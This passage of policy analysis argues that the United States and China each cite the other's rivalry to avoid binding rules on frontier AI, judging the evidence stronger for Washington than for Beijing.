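The third reading is that each government cites the other to avoid constraints. The evidence is direct for America, since Trump and Johnson both answered questions about safety rules by talking about China. It is weaker for Beijing. Chinese officials cite American hostility when they reject American proposals, but they have not publicly given it as the reason for leaving frontier models without binding rules at home, and they have kept burdensome rules on content despite the rivalry. Neither country joined the declaration on military AI at A Coruña, though either could have signed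 it without the other.
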